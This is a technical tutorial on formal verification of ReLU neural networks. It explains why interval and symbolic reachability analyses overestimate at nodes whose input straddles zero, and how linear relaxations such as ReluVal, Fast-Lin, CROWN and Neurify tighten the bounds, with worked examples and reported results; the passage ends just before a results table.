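# ReLU nodes whose input range crosses zero: where reachability analysis overestimates, and how linear relaxations reduce the error

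## What reachability analysis computes and why shared inputs cause overestimation

Reachability analysis of a neural network computes a set that contains every output the network can give when its inputs vary over a stated range. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of a system for all inputs instead of testing samples. Such proofs matter most where a rare wrong output could cause serious harm. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property requires the network's score for the advisory "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the unmanned aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Infinitely many inputs meet these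 conditions, so sampling alone cannot prove the property.

The ACAS Xu networks, like many others, use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(p) = max(0, p), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its graph is two straight pieces that meet at zero. A node is easy to analyse if its input stays on one side of zero over the whole input range. Nearly all the difficulty comes from nodes whose input can fall on either side, and much of the research on verifying ReLU networks is about approximating these nodes without losing too much precision.

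### Networks, input boxes and reachable sets

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, without loops. Write x for the list of inputs and set z₀ = x. Layer k then computes

pₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + cₖ and zₖ = ReLU(pₖ),

where Wₖ is a matrix of weights, cₖ is a list of constants (the biases), and ReLU acts on each entry separately. Each entry of pₖ is the *pre-activation* of one node: a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and the number that enters the ReLU. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so its pre-activations are the network's outputs, y = f(x).

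The analyst specifies the allowed inputs as a box, with one interval for each input. The *reachable set* is the set of all f(x) for x in the box. For a single output y, this set is an interval because f is continuous, and it runs from the smallest value of y to the largest. Verification means checking whether the reachable set lies inside a set of acceptable outputs, for example all y up to 20.

Finding the reachable set exactly takes a lot of computation in general, so most methods compute an *overapproximation*, a set that contains all reachable outputs and possibly others. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, call a method *sound* if a property holds whenever the method reports that it does. A sound bound therefore never excludes a value the network can produce. A *complete* method, given enough time, never returns "unknown" and reports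 a violation only where there is one.

Overapproximations are sound but generally not complete. If the computed set lies inside the acceptable set, so does the true reachable set, and the property is proved, however loose the computation was. If the computed set extends outside the acceptable set, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the unacceptable values. A failed proof is therefore not a counterexample, which is a particular input that gives an unacceptable output when someone runs the network on it. Liu and colleagues point out that a solver may still return "violated" because its overapproximation leaves the acceptable set, even though the property holds. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), who present the tool Neurify in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat any input from an approximate analysis as only a candidate counterexample and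 run the network on it to check whether the violation is real.

### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

The cheapest overapproximation comes from interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through a calculation in place of each number. A ReLU network needs only a few rules:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- w[a, b] = [wa, wb] for a weight w of zero or more, and [wb, wa] for a negative one
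- ReLU([a, b]) = [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)], because ReLU never decreases

The lower limit of a pre-activation combines the lower limits of the nodes with positive weights and the upper limits of the nodes with negative weights. The reverse holds for the upper limit.

The rules are sound, meaning that the interval they compute for the box contains f(x) for every x in the box. Under each rule, enlarging an input interval never removes values from the output interval. A single input x is an interval of width zero, for which the rules compute exactly f(x). Since the box contains x, the interval computed for the box contains f(x). This argument assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, give the example of a node with range [0.00000001, 0.00000002]. Rounded to seven decimal places, this range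 becomes [0, 0], and multiplying it by a weight of 1,000 still gives [0, 0] instead of the correct [0.00001, 0.00002]. Their tool, ReluVal, avoids the error by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

Sound intervals can still be far too wide. Kearfott notes in *Interval Computations* that the rule for each elementary operation gives that operation's exact range, but applying the rules through a chain of operations may not give the exact range of the result. On [0, 1], for example, the rules give [−1, 0] for x(x − 1), whose true range is [−1/4, 0].

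The ReluVal paper gives an even simpler example. One input x feeds two nodes that compute 2x and −x, and the output is their sum, f(x) = 2x − x. For x in [0, 1], the first node ranges over [0, 2] and the second over [−1, 0], so interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2]. But f(x) = x, so its actual range is [0, 1]. An output of 2 would require x = 1 at the first node and x = 0 at the second. This is called the *dependency problem*, and it occurs because the two nodes share an input but interval arithmetic combines their ranges as if they varied independently.

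### A small aircraft network

Wang and colleagues illustrate the same effect in a toy steering network. Its inputs are the distance x₁ to an intruding aircraft, between 4 and 6, and the aircraft's approach angle x₂, between 1 and 5. Two hidden ReLU nodes have pre-activations 2x₁ + 3x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The output, a steering angle, is the first node's value minus the second's, and the analyst wants to prove that it never exceeds 20.

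| Quantity | Expression in the inputs | Plain intervals | Range of the expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden node | 2x₁ + 3x₂ | [11, 27] | [11, 27] |
| Second hidden node | x₁ + x₂ | [5, 11] | [5, 11] |
| Output | x₁ + 2x₂ | [0, 22] | [6, 16] |

With plain intervals, the computed output range is [0, 22], so the proof fails. An output of 22 requires the first node to give 27 and the second to give 5. The first node gives 27 only at x₁ = 6, x₂ = 5, and the second gives 5 only at x₁ = 4, x₂ = 1, so no input produces both values.

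As the inputs vary over their box, the pair of hidden-node values fills a thin parallelogram of area 8. The two intervals describe the rectangle around it, which has area 16 × 6 = 96, so eleven twelfths of the rectangle is unreachable. Kearfott uses the term "wrapping effect" for this kind of overestimation, in which a box has to enclose a slanted set.

The analysis can avoid this overestimation by carrying expressions instead of numbers. Both pre-activations are positive over the whole box, so each ReLU returns its input unchanged, and the output is (2x₁ + 3x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂. Substituting the interval endpoints gives a minimum of 4 + 2 = 6 and a maximum of 6 + 10 = 16, which proves the property. Both values are exact because each input occurs once in the simplified expression and can take whichever end of its interval gives the minimum or maximum. The exact range of any linear expression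 (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) over a box can be computed the same way, in one pass through the coefficients.

In trained networks the gap can be very large. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, bounded the outputs of six published networks for input intervals 0.02 wide, first with plain intervals and then with expressions. The average output width fell from about 210 to 0.41. Most of the 210 comes from one network with four layers of 1,024 nodes, whose width fell from 1,088.51 to 1.20. The smallest network, with three layers of 50, improved much less, from 4.70 to 0.62. The second method also overestimates, because it must approximate every ReLU whose input can take either sign. The true widths are therefore no larger than the ones it gives, so plain intervals overestimate by at least the ratio of the two methods'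 widths.

### The three cases of a ReLU node

The toy network was simple to analyze because both of its ReLUs passed their inputs through unchanged. In general, a node has *pre-activation bounds* l and u, which are numbers proved to lie below and above its pre-activation for every input in the box. Three cases can arise.

- If l ≥ 0, the node is always active. Its output equals its pre-activation, and the expression passes through unchanged.
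- If u ≤ 0, the node is always inactive. Its output is 0 everywhere on the box.
- If l < 0 < u, the bounds leave both possibilities open. This is a *straddling node*.

Nodes of the first two kinds are *stable*. They add no overestimation, because each is exactly a linear function of its input on this box.

No linear expression can exactly represent the output of a node whose pre-activation actually takes both signs. If the pre-activation is linear in the inputs, then along a straight line from an input where it is negative to one where it is positive, the node's output stays at zero and then rises. A linear expression changes at a constant rate along that line, so it cannot match both parts. The analyst therefore has to approximate the node's output, usually with constants, as in ReluVal, or with straight lines below and above the ReLU curve, an approach called linear relaxation.

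The analysis loses the exact relationship between the node's output and the inputs, which is needed when later layers combine the node with others. The node's own output range is still exactly 0 to u if l and u are the exact limits of its pre-activation.

Whether a node counts as straddling depends on the bounds as well as on the network. Suppose the toy network had another ReLU node whose pre-activation was the steering angle minus 1. Plain intervals would give it the bounds −1 and 21, so it would count as straddling. But its pre-activation equals x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, which has the range [5, 15], so the node is always active. Loose bounds in early layers can therefore make nodes in later layers count as straddling, and each of those nodes then needs its own approximation.

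### Without straddling nodes the bounds are exact

Linear layers and stable nodes preserve expressions exactly, so a network made only of these should have exact bounds. Wang and colleagues prove this by induction over the layers in the appendix to the Neurify paper. They show that if no node before layer k is straddling, the analysis gives each node in layer k a linear expression in the inputs that equals the node's pre-activation at every point of the box.

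The claim holds for the first layer because p₁ = W₁x + c₁ is linear in the inputs. Now suppose it holds for layer k, and that layer k has no straddling node either. Each node in layer k is then always active or always inactive, so its output is either its exact expression or 0, both of which are linear in the inputs. Every pre-activation in layer k + 1 is a weighted sum of these outputs plus a constant, so it is linear in the inputs too. No step involves an approximation, so the new expressions are also exact, and the claim holds for layer k + 1.

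When no node straddles zero on the input box, the whole network, however deep, reduces to a single linear layer there. Each output is then an exact linear expression in the inputs, and evaluating that expression over the box gives the output's exact range. In a network that does have straddling nodes, pre-activation bounds computed this way are exact up to and including the first layer that contains one, and approximation begins with that layer's outputs.

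The number of nodes that straddle zero depends on the network and the size of the box. Wang and colleagues observe that in most networks only a small proportion do so for a given input range. Those few are enough to make the exact problem hard, because a direct case analysis that tries each of n straddling nodes as active and as inactive faces up to 2ⁿ combinations, and no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-complete, which means that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on all networks unless P = NP. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps in that proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also proved that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU nodes is kept within a fixed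 limit. Stable nodes do not count towards that limit, since the analyst can replace each with its linear expression on the given box, so the time needed for an exact answer depends mainly on the number of straddling nodes.

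## Replacing a straddling node by constants

The simplest way to avoid an exact case analysis is to replace each straddling node's output with a constant lower bound of 0 and a constant upper bound of u, where u is the upper bound on the node's pre-activation. Both bounds are sound because a ReLU never returns less than 0, and it cannot return more than u if its input is at most u. Replacing a node's expression with its numerical minimum and maximum is called *concretisation*.

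Wang and colleagues built ReluVal around this step in 2018. They superseded it the same year with Neurify, which used straight lines instead of constants. They found Neurify about 20 times faster on average. ReluVal's algorithm is still the easiest place to see where the error enters, and Neurify follows the same layer-by-layer procedure.

### ReluVal's procedure

For each node, ReluVal stores a lower expression L(x) and an upper expression U(x), both linear in the network's inputs. The node's true value always lies between them. ReluVal works through the network one layer at a time and takes four steps at each hidden node.

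1. It builds the expressions for the pre-activation. In the first layer, both equal the node's weighted sum of the inputs plus its constant. In later layers, it combines the previous layer's expressions as interval arithmetic combines limits, swapping upper and lower where a weight is negative.
2. It evaluates both expressions over the input box. The minimum of L is the bound l, and the maximum of U is the bound u.
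3. It compares l and u with zero to classify the node as always active, always inactive or straddling.
4. It passes on bounds for the ReLU's output. An always active node keeps both expressions, and an always inactive node gets 0 for both. For a straddling node, the lower expression becomes 0, and the upper expression either stays or becomes the constant u.

The second step takes little computation. For an expression a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d + b, Liu and colleagues take the value at the centre of the box, then subtract |a₁|r₁ + … + |a_d|r_d to get the minimum or add the same sum to get the maximum, where rᵢ is half the width of input i's interval.

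L and U are the same expression until the calculation meets its first straddling node. Any gap between them after that comes from concretisation.

### When the upper expression can stay

The fourth step needs a rule for the upper expression. Let p(x) be the node's true pre-activation. A sound upper bound must be at least ReLU(p(x)) at every point x in the box. Since p(x) ≤ U(x) and ReLU never decreases, ReLU(p(x)) is at most max(0, U(x)).

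If the minimum of U over the box is at least 0, then max(0, U(x)) equals U(x), and the expression can stay. Wherever U is negative, it is not a valid upper bound, because the node's output is never below 0. The constant u is valid in both cases, but U is better when it is valid throughout the box, because it never exceeds u and preserves the dependence on the inputs.

In the first layer, L and U are equal, so the minimum of a straddling node's upper expression is l, which is negative, and the expression must be replaced by the constant. A straddling node can keep its upper expression only in deeper layers, where L and U differ.

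The ReluVal paper is inconsistent about when to keep a node's upper expression. Its Algorithm 1 tests the expression's minimum, as the derivation requires, but the explanatory text in a preprint version keeps the expression whenever its maximum is positive. There, Wang and colleagues give ReLU(6x + 1) the bounds 0 and 6x + 1 for x in [−1, 1]. These bounds are unsound because at x = −1 the upper bound is −5, below the node's output of 0. The correct upper bound is the constant 7.

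Liu and colleagues' version of the algorithm also tests the minimum, but it keeps the expression when the minimum is exactly 0, whereas Algorithm 1 switches to the constant. Both choices are sound, but keeping the expression is tighter.

### Example A: one straddling node

A network with one input is enough to show what concretisation costs. Let x lie in [−2, 1], and let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x + 2) and y = h₁ − h₂ + 2.

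The second node's pre-activation ranges over [0, 3], so the node is always active and h₂ = x + 2. The output is therefore y = ReLU(x) − x. This equals −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so the true range of y is [0, 2].

The first node straddles zero, with l = −2 and u = 1. ReluVal replaces its output with the constants 0 and 1 and keeps x + 2 for the second node, which gives

−x ≤ y ≤ 1 − x.

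The lower expression reaches its minimum of −1 at x = 1, and the upper expression reaches its maximum of 3 at x = −2. The computed range is [−1, 3], which has width 4, while the true range has width 2.

The computed range extends one unit beyond the true range at each end. An output of 3 would require x = −2 and h₁ = 1, but h₁ is 0 at x = −2 and the network returns 2. An output of −1 would require x = 1 and h₁ = 0, but h₁ is 1 at x = 1 and the network returns 0. When x is positive, h₁ equals x and cancels the −x from the second node. Concretisation replaces h₁ with constant bounds, which cannot cancel the −x.

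Plain intervals give the same result in example A, since [0, 1] − [0, 3] + 2 = [−1, 3]. Cancellation needs two expressions that share an input, and only the second node still has one. Wang and colleagues show that ReluVal's bounds are never wider than those from plain intervals.

The example also shows why the rule for the upper expression matters. If the analyst kept x as the upper bound on h₁, the upper bound on y would be x − (x + 2) + 2 = 0, which is wrong because the network returns 2 at x = −2.

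Concretising one node can make a later node appear to straddle zero. Suppose y + 0.5 enters another ReLU. Its true range is [0.5, 2.5], so this node is always active. However, the computed lower and upper expressions for its pre-activation are 0.5 − x and 1.5 − x, which give l = −0.5 and u = 3.5, so ReluVal classifies the node as straddling. ReluVal keeps the upper expression, whose minimum is 0.5, but replaces the lower one with 0. The lower expression therefore loses its dependence on x only because the bounds on h₁ were loose.

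### What later layers can no longer use

*Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) says that concretising a node loses all the dependencies preserved up to that node. If both of the node's expressions become constants, later layers receive only the range [0, u] for its output. The other nodes keep their expressions, but these are no longer linked to the concretised node.

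ReluVal treats two uses of the same concretised node as independent. Suppose two nodes in the next layer each copy h₁, and the output subtracts one copy from the other. The true output is always 0, but ReluVal gives each copy the bounds 0 and 1, so it computes the range [−1, 1] for the output.

The method in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) can avoid this error. It starts with the inputs as free variables and writes other nodes as linear expressions in the free variables where possible. A straddling node has no single linear expression, so it becomes a new free variable with its own range. Both copies then equal h₁, so their difference is h₁ − h₁ = 0.

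Example A does not improve, however, because the new variable h₁ is still unconstrained by x. The output is h₁ − x, with h₁ anywhere in [0, 1] and x anywhere in [−2, 1], so its range is again [−1, 3].

Replacing the node by either constant, 0 or u, changes its output by at most u. If the node feeds the output directly with weight w, concretising it therefore moves each end of the output range by at most |w|u. In Example A, w = 1 and u = 1, and the error reaches this limit at both ends. In a deeper network, the weights of later layers multiply the error, and the error may grow further if it causes more nodes to straddle zero.

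### ReluVal's results

Wang and colleagues report in the introduction to the ReluVal paper that carrying expressions reduced the error in estimated output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain intervals. They do not say there which networks or input ranges this figure covers, so it is hard to compare with results for other methods.

When a bound is inconclusive, ReluVal halves an input range and analyses both parts again. In another test, carrying expressions instead of plain intervals through this process reduced the average number of successive halvings by up to 49.28% and the running time by 99.99%. Such a large reduction in time is plausible because each round of halving can double the number of pieces, so ten rounds can produce about a thousand pieces and twenty about a million.

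The main comparison was with Reluplex, the exact solver of Katz and colleagues. Wang and colleagues ran both tools on the same machine on fifteen properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, ten of them from the Reluplex paper. There are 45 of these networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 nodes. The reported average speed-up was 200 times, but the results for individual properties varied widely:

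| Property | Reluplex time (seconds) | ReluVal time (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 443,560 (timed out) | 14,603 | more than 30 |
| 2 | 123,420 | 117,243 | about 1 |
| 6 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
| 12 | 2,556 | 0.104 | about 24,600 |

For the first property, ReluVal finished in about four hours, while Reluplex had no answer after more than five days. Over all fifteen properties, ReluVal took about 178,000 seconds and Reluplex at least 1.5 million, a ratio of about 8.5. This is far below the reported average because two thirds of ReluVal's total time went to property 2, where it was hardly faster than Reluplex. The times also don't depend only on the quality of the bounds, since ReluVal can analyse separate pieces of the input box in parallel.

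ReluVal also tests the midpoint of each piece for a violation. Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for violations by following the network's gradient from chosen starting inputs. ReluVal found a violation in all 40 cases known to contain one. The attack found one in 24 of those cases with 50 starting inputs and in 6 with 10.

The results were weaker on a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and two hidden layers of 512 nodes. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen test images, Wang and colleagues tried to prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the network's answer. They succeeded for 956 images when each pixel value could change by up to 1, and for 721 when it could change by up to 2. The share fell close to zero as the allowed change increased to 5. In their introduction,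 they report a success rate of 39.4% on 5,000 images for changes of up to 5, which does not fit this decline.

The images without a proof may still be safe, and some of the runs simply timed out.

### Why the bounds weaken as the input range grows

A wider input box makes more nodes straddle. If a first-layer node has pre-activation c at the centre of the box and every input can vary by up to r in either direction, the node's bounds are c − rS and c + rS, where S is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The node straddles zero when rS exceeds |c|. A first-layer node has 784 weights in the digit network, compared with five in an ACAS Xu network, so even a small change per pixel can be enough to make it straddle.

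Each straddling node also costs more as u grows. In example A, the analyst can vary the input range and see both effects:

| Range of x | True range of y | Computed range of y | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | 0 |
| [−0.01, 1] | [0, 0.01] | [−1, 1.01] | 2 |
| [−2, 1] | [0, 2] | [−1, 3] | 2 |
| [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | [−2, 4] | 4 |

On [0, 1] the first node is always active, and the bounds are exact. Moving the lower end of the range to −0.01 makes the node straddle zero, and the excess width jumps from 0 to 2. The node's output still equals x on almost the whole range, but concretisation discards that relationship, so the error is as large as it is on [−2, 1]. Raising the upper end from 1 to 2 doubles both u and the excess width.

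The reverse happens on very small boxes. In one ACAS Xu test, Wang and colleagues varied the distance to the intruding aircraft from 400 to 10,000 feet and fixed the other four inputs. ReluVal divided this range into about 262,000 pieces, with an average width below 0.04 feet. It proved the property on 163,915 pieces, found violations in 98,229 and left one undecided.

Dividing the box can therefore compensate for concretisation when there are few inputs, as in ACAS Xu. It is much less effective for images, because halving one of 784 pixel ranges leaves the other 783 unchanged.

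### Where plain intervals are still useful

Plain intervals discard even the expressions that ReluVal keeps, but they require only two numbers per node and little more computation than running the network twice. In the digit network, each expression has 784 coefficients and a constant, so passing it through one weight takes 785 multiplications, whereas plain intervals need one for each bound. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so passing an expression through a weight takes six multiplications.

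Interval bounds are common in training for provable robustness, where speed is especially important because the program may have to recompute the bounds at every step.

Some exact methods also need bounds that are safe but not tight. One approach encodes the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input p and output z, the program adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, together with the constraints

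z ≥ 0, z ≥ p, z ≤ mδ and z ≤ p + m(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, these constraints force z = p, and if δ = 0, they force z = 0. The encoding is exact as long as the constant m is at least |l| and |u| for every node. Liu and colleagues suggest interval arithmetic as one way to find such a value. A larger m does not change the exact solution, but separate bounds for each node give a tighter encoding.

Loose values of l and u do more harm in approximations whose shape depends on them. Wang and colleagues criticize an earlier method by Ehlers for this reason. It enclosed each straddling ReLU between straight lines but took l and u from plain intervals, so its output bounds contained large overestimation errors.

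## Replacing a straddling node by straight lines

A straddling node has a pre-activation p that ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u, and an output z = ReLU(p). Constant bounds on z don't record how z depends on p. A *linear relaxation* keeps part of that dependence by placing straight lines below and above the ReLU curve between l and u. Each line is a multiple of p plus a constant, so the analysis can still combine it with other expressions in the inputs at later layers.

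### The upper line

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, (l, 0) and (u, u):

z ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l).

Subtracting the ReLU from the line shows that this bound is sound. For p ≤ 0 the difference is u(p − l)/(u − l), which is never negative because p is at least l. For p ≥ 0 it is −l(u − p)/(u − l), which is never negative because p is at most u. The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the error is largest at p = 0, where it equals

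−ul/(u − l).

No sound upper line is lower than u(p − l)/(u − l) at any p from l to u. Such a line must be at least 0 at p = l and at least u at p = u. Any p in this range is a weighted average (1 − t)l + tu, with t = (p − l)/(u − l). The line's value at p is the same weighted average of its values at the two ends, so it is at least tu = u(p − l)/(u − l).

*Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lists a family of sound upper lines, a(p − l), with a anywhere from u/(u − l) to 1. They all start at (l, 0), and the one with the smallest slope is the line given above. That line is the lowest of them over the input range, so l and u alone determine which single upper line to use.

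### The lower lines and the triangle

Many lines can serve as the lower bound. ReLU(p) is the larger of 0 and p, so both are sound lower bounds, and so is any weighted average of them. These averages are the lines αp, where the *lower slope* α can be anything from 0 to 1. No single α is best for every p, because α = 0 gives the exact output when p is negative and α = 1 does when p is positive.

Other lower lines can be ignored because each lies on or below a line kp with k between 0 and 1. A sound lower line kp + m cannot be positive at p = 0, so m ≤ 0. If k is between 0 and 1, the line kp is therefore at least as high everywhere. If k is greater than 1, the line is at most u at p = u and falls faster than p to the left, so it never rises above p. If k is negative, the line is at most 0 at p = l and falls to the right, so it never rises above 0.

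Using both extreme lower lines together gives the *triangle relaxation*:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ p and z ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l).

The corners of this triangle are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three lie on the ReLU's graph, so every convex region that contains the graph also contains the triangle. The triangle's vertical height at p = 0 is −ul/(u − l), which is the upper line's largest error. Its width is u − l, so its area is half the product of the two, −ul/2.

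Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used these three constraints to build a linear approximation of a whole network. A linear programming solver, which optimises a linear expression under linear constraints, can then bound the network's output. Ehlers computed initial values of l and u with interval arithmetic and tightened them with linear programs.

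The triangle also follows from the mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU. With separate constants for the two sides, that encoding has the constraints z ≤ uδ and z ≤ p − l(1 − δ), where δ is 0 or 1. If δ may instead be any number from 0 to 1, the first constraint requires δ ≥ z/u. Because l is negative, the second is loosest when δ is as small as possible, and substituting z/u for δ gives z ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l) again. The bound depends on the constants. For l = −2 and u = 1, a single constant m = 2 on both sides would give z ≤ (p + 2)/2, which allows an output of 1 at p = 0, whereas the upper line allows only 2/3.

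A linear program can use both lower lines at once. Methods that keep one lower and one upper linear expression per node are much faster, but they must use one value of α for each bound they compute, because the larger of two linear expressions is not linear.

### How the error depends on where zero falls

For a fixed width u − l, the upper line's error depends on where zero lies in the interval. If zero lies a fraction t of the way from l to u, the largest error is t(1 − t)(u − l). It is greatest when zero is in the middle, where it equals a quarter of the width, and it vanishes as zero approaches either end. The constant upper bound has a largest error of u, so it depends on the position of zero in a quite different way. The following intervals all have width 3:

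| l | u | Largest error of the constant u | Largest error of the upper line | Area of the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.145 |
| −2 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.097 | 0.145 |

For a node that is nearly always inactive, the line is hardly better than the constant. For a node that is nearly always active, its largest error is thirty times smaller. Constants did worst on exactly such nodes, as in example A with x in [−0.01, 1], where they gave the range [−1, 1.01]. With the upper line and α = 1, the bounds on y = ReLU(x) − x become

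0 ≤ y ≤ (0.01 − 0.01x)/1.01,

and the computed range is [0, 0.01], which is exact.

The largest error also equals 1/(1/u + 1/|l|), which grows with both u and |l|. Loose pre-activation bounds therefore make the relaxation worse even when the node's true input range straddles zero. Doubling both l and u doubles the largest error and quadruples the area of the triangle.

### Parallel lines

Several early methods give the lower line the same slope as the upper one, so α = u/(u − l). *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses this pair to speed up its algorithm, Fast-Lin. Between parallel lines, the node's output equals its pre-activation times a fixed slope, plus an unknown amount between 0 and −ul/(u − l). If every straddling node has this form, the lower and upper bounds on the network's output differ only in their constants,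 so the program needs to compute their coefficients only once.

In 2018, Wong and Kolter derived the same layer-by-layer procedure differently, from the dual of a linear program (a companion problem whose solutions bound the original). The tool DeepZ also uses parallel lines, because it propagates sets called zonotopes, which can represent only parallel pairs.

Neurify also uses parallel lines. *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021) credits Fast-Lin with the first linear bounds of this kind and places Neurify later, but Wang and colleagues describe Fast-Lin as concurrent work. Their mathematical reason for choosing parallel lines is that they minimise the largest error on each side.

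The upper line is already the best possible, so only the lower line needs an argument. The gap between the ReLU and αp is greatest at the ends of the interval. It is α|l| at p = l and (1 − α)u at p = u. As α increases, the first gap grows and the second shrinks, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

α|l| = (1 − α)u, which gives α = u/(u − l).

Both gaps then equal −ul/(u − l), the same as the upper line's largest error. The proof by Wang and colleagues also covers lines that miss the origin. If a lower line had smaller gaps than this at both ends, it would be positive at p = 0 and so would not be a lower bound.

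On this basis they call their relaxation the tightest achievable. This is true of the largest error at a single node, but it does not guarantee the tightest output bound. The criterion treats the errors at l and u as equally important, whereas the output bound may depend on only one of them. It also does not account for the node's weight in the next layer or for other nodes that share its inputs.

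### Choosing 0 or 1 by area

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) dropped the requirement that the lines be parallel. Its method, CROWN, lets the lower line have any slope α from 0 to 1 and by default picks the slope that leaves the smallest area between that line and the ReLU.

That area consists of two small triangles. The one to the left of zero has area αl²/2, and the one to the right has area (1 − α)u²/2. Adding the triangle relaxation gives the total area between the upper line and αp:

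−ul/2 + [αl² + (1 − α)u²]/2.

The area is a linear function of α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. When u = |l|, every slope gives the same area, so choosing α = 1 is a convention.

*Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) attributes the same adaptive line to the tool DeepPoly, published in 2019. Fast-Lin is a special case of CROWN with α fixed at u/(u − l). For a straddling node, that value is never 0 or 1, so the area rule, which chooses 0 or 1, could select it only if the tie were broken differently.

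### Example A with straight lines

In example A the first node has l = −2 and u = 1, so its upper line is (x + 2)/3 and the parallel lower line is x/3. The output is y = h₁ − x. Substituting the upper line for h₁ gives

y ≤ (x + 2)/3 − x = (2 − 2x)/3,

whose maximum is 2, at x = −2. This is the true maximum, whereas the constant u gave 3. Substituting αx gives y ≥ −(1 − α)x, whose minimum is −(1 − α), at x = 1. The lower end of the computed range therefore depends on the slope:

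| Bounds on h₁ | Area | Largest error of the lower bound | Computed range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants 0 and 1 | 3 | 1 | [−1, 3] |
| Upper line, slope 0 | 1.5 | 1 | [−1, 2] |
| Upper line, slope 1/3 | 2 | 2/3 | [−2/3, 2] |
| Upper line, slope 1 | 3 | 2 | [0, 2] |
| Triangle | 1 | 0 | [0, 2] |

The area rule sets the slope to 0 because |l| is larger than u. Of the three slopes, this one gives the worst lower bound here, −1, the same as with constant bounds. The parallel line has a larger area but improves the bound to −2/3. Slope 1 has the largest area and the largest error, but it gives the exact lower bound of 0.

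The lower expression is smallest at x = 1, so only the lower line's error at that point matters. A line with slope 1 has no error there. Its error of 2 at x = −2 doesn't matter, because −x is large at that end of the range and the output is far above its minimum.

Changing a sign in the network reverses the ranking. If the output is ReLU(x) + x instead, its true range is [−2, 2] and its lower bound is (1 + α)x, which is smallest at x = −2. Slope 0 then gives the exact minimum of −2, while slope 1/3 gives −8/3 and slope 1 gives −4. The node and its pre-activation bounds are the same in both networks, so no rule based only on l and u can choose the best slope in both. Later methods therefore choose α by optimising the output bound.

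The triangle gives the exact range in both cases because the output is a linear function of (x, h₁), and a linear function has the same minimum and maximum over a set of points as over the smallest convex region containing them. This argument covers only one straddling node with one input. With more nodes, a separate triangle for each may still allow combinations of outputs that the network cannot produce.

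### Neurify's treatment of deeper layers

In deeper layers, Neurify, like ReluVal, bounds each pre-activation with a lower expression L and an upper expression U. The simplest relaxation would set l to the minimum of L and u to the maximum of U, and apply the same pair of lines to both expressions.

Neurify instead treats the lower bound L and the upper bound U separately. Since L ≤ p ≤ U and the ReLU never decreases, ReLU(L) ≤ ReLU(p) ≤ ReLU(U). It is therefore enough to bound ReLU(L) from below by a line over the range of L, and ReLU(U) from above by a line over the range of U. If L is never positive, ReLU(L) is 0, and if U is never negative, ReLU(U) is just U.

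Example A shows the gain if y + 0.5 enters another ReLU, as before. With parallel lines at the first node, the new node has

L = 0.5 − 2x/3, with range [−1/6, 11/6], and
U = 7/6 − 2x/3, with range [1/2, 5/2].

A shared relaxation would use l = −1/6 and u = 5/2 and add an error of up to 0.156 on each side. Neurify leaves U unchanged, because it is always positive, and multiplies L by 11/12, which adds an error of at most 0.153. Most of the improvement is therefore on the upper side. The new node is actually always active, so the remaining error comes from the earlier relaxation. A slope of 1 at the first node would have given L = 0.5, which would have shown that the new node is active.

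The list of conditions in the Neurify paper appears to contain misprints, so it is safer to derive the cases from the inequality above when implementing this step. Two of the four listed cases have identical conditions but different lower bounds. Both also keep U as the upper bound even though U's minimum may be negative, which would be unsound.

### Neurify's measurements

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on output widths with three networks that recognise MNIST digits. They used 100 random images and let each pixel vary by up to 1, 5, 10, 15 or 25. The table gives the mean width of the computed output ranges:

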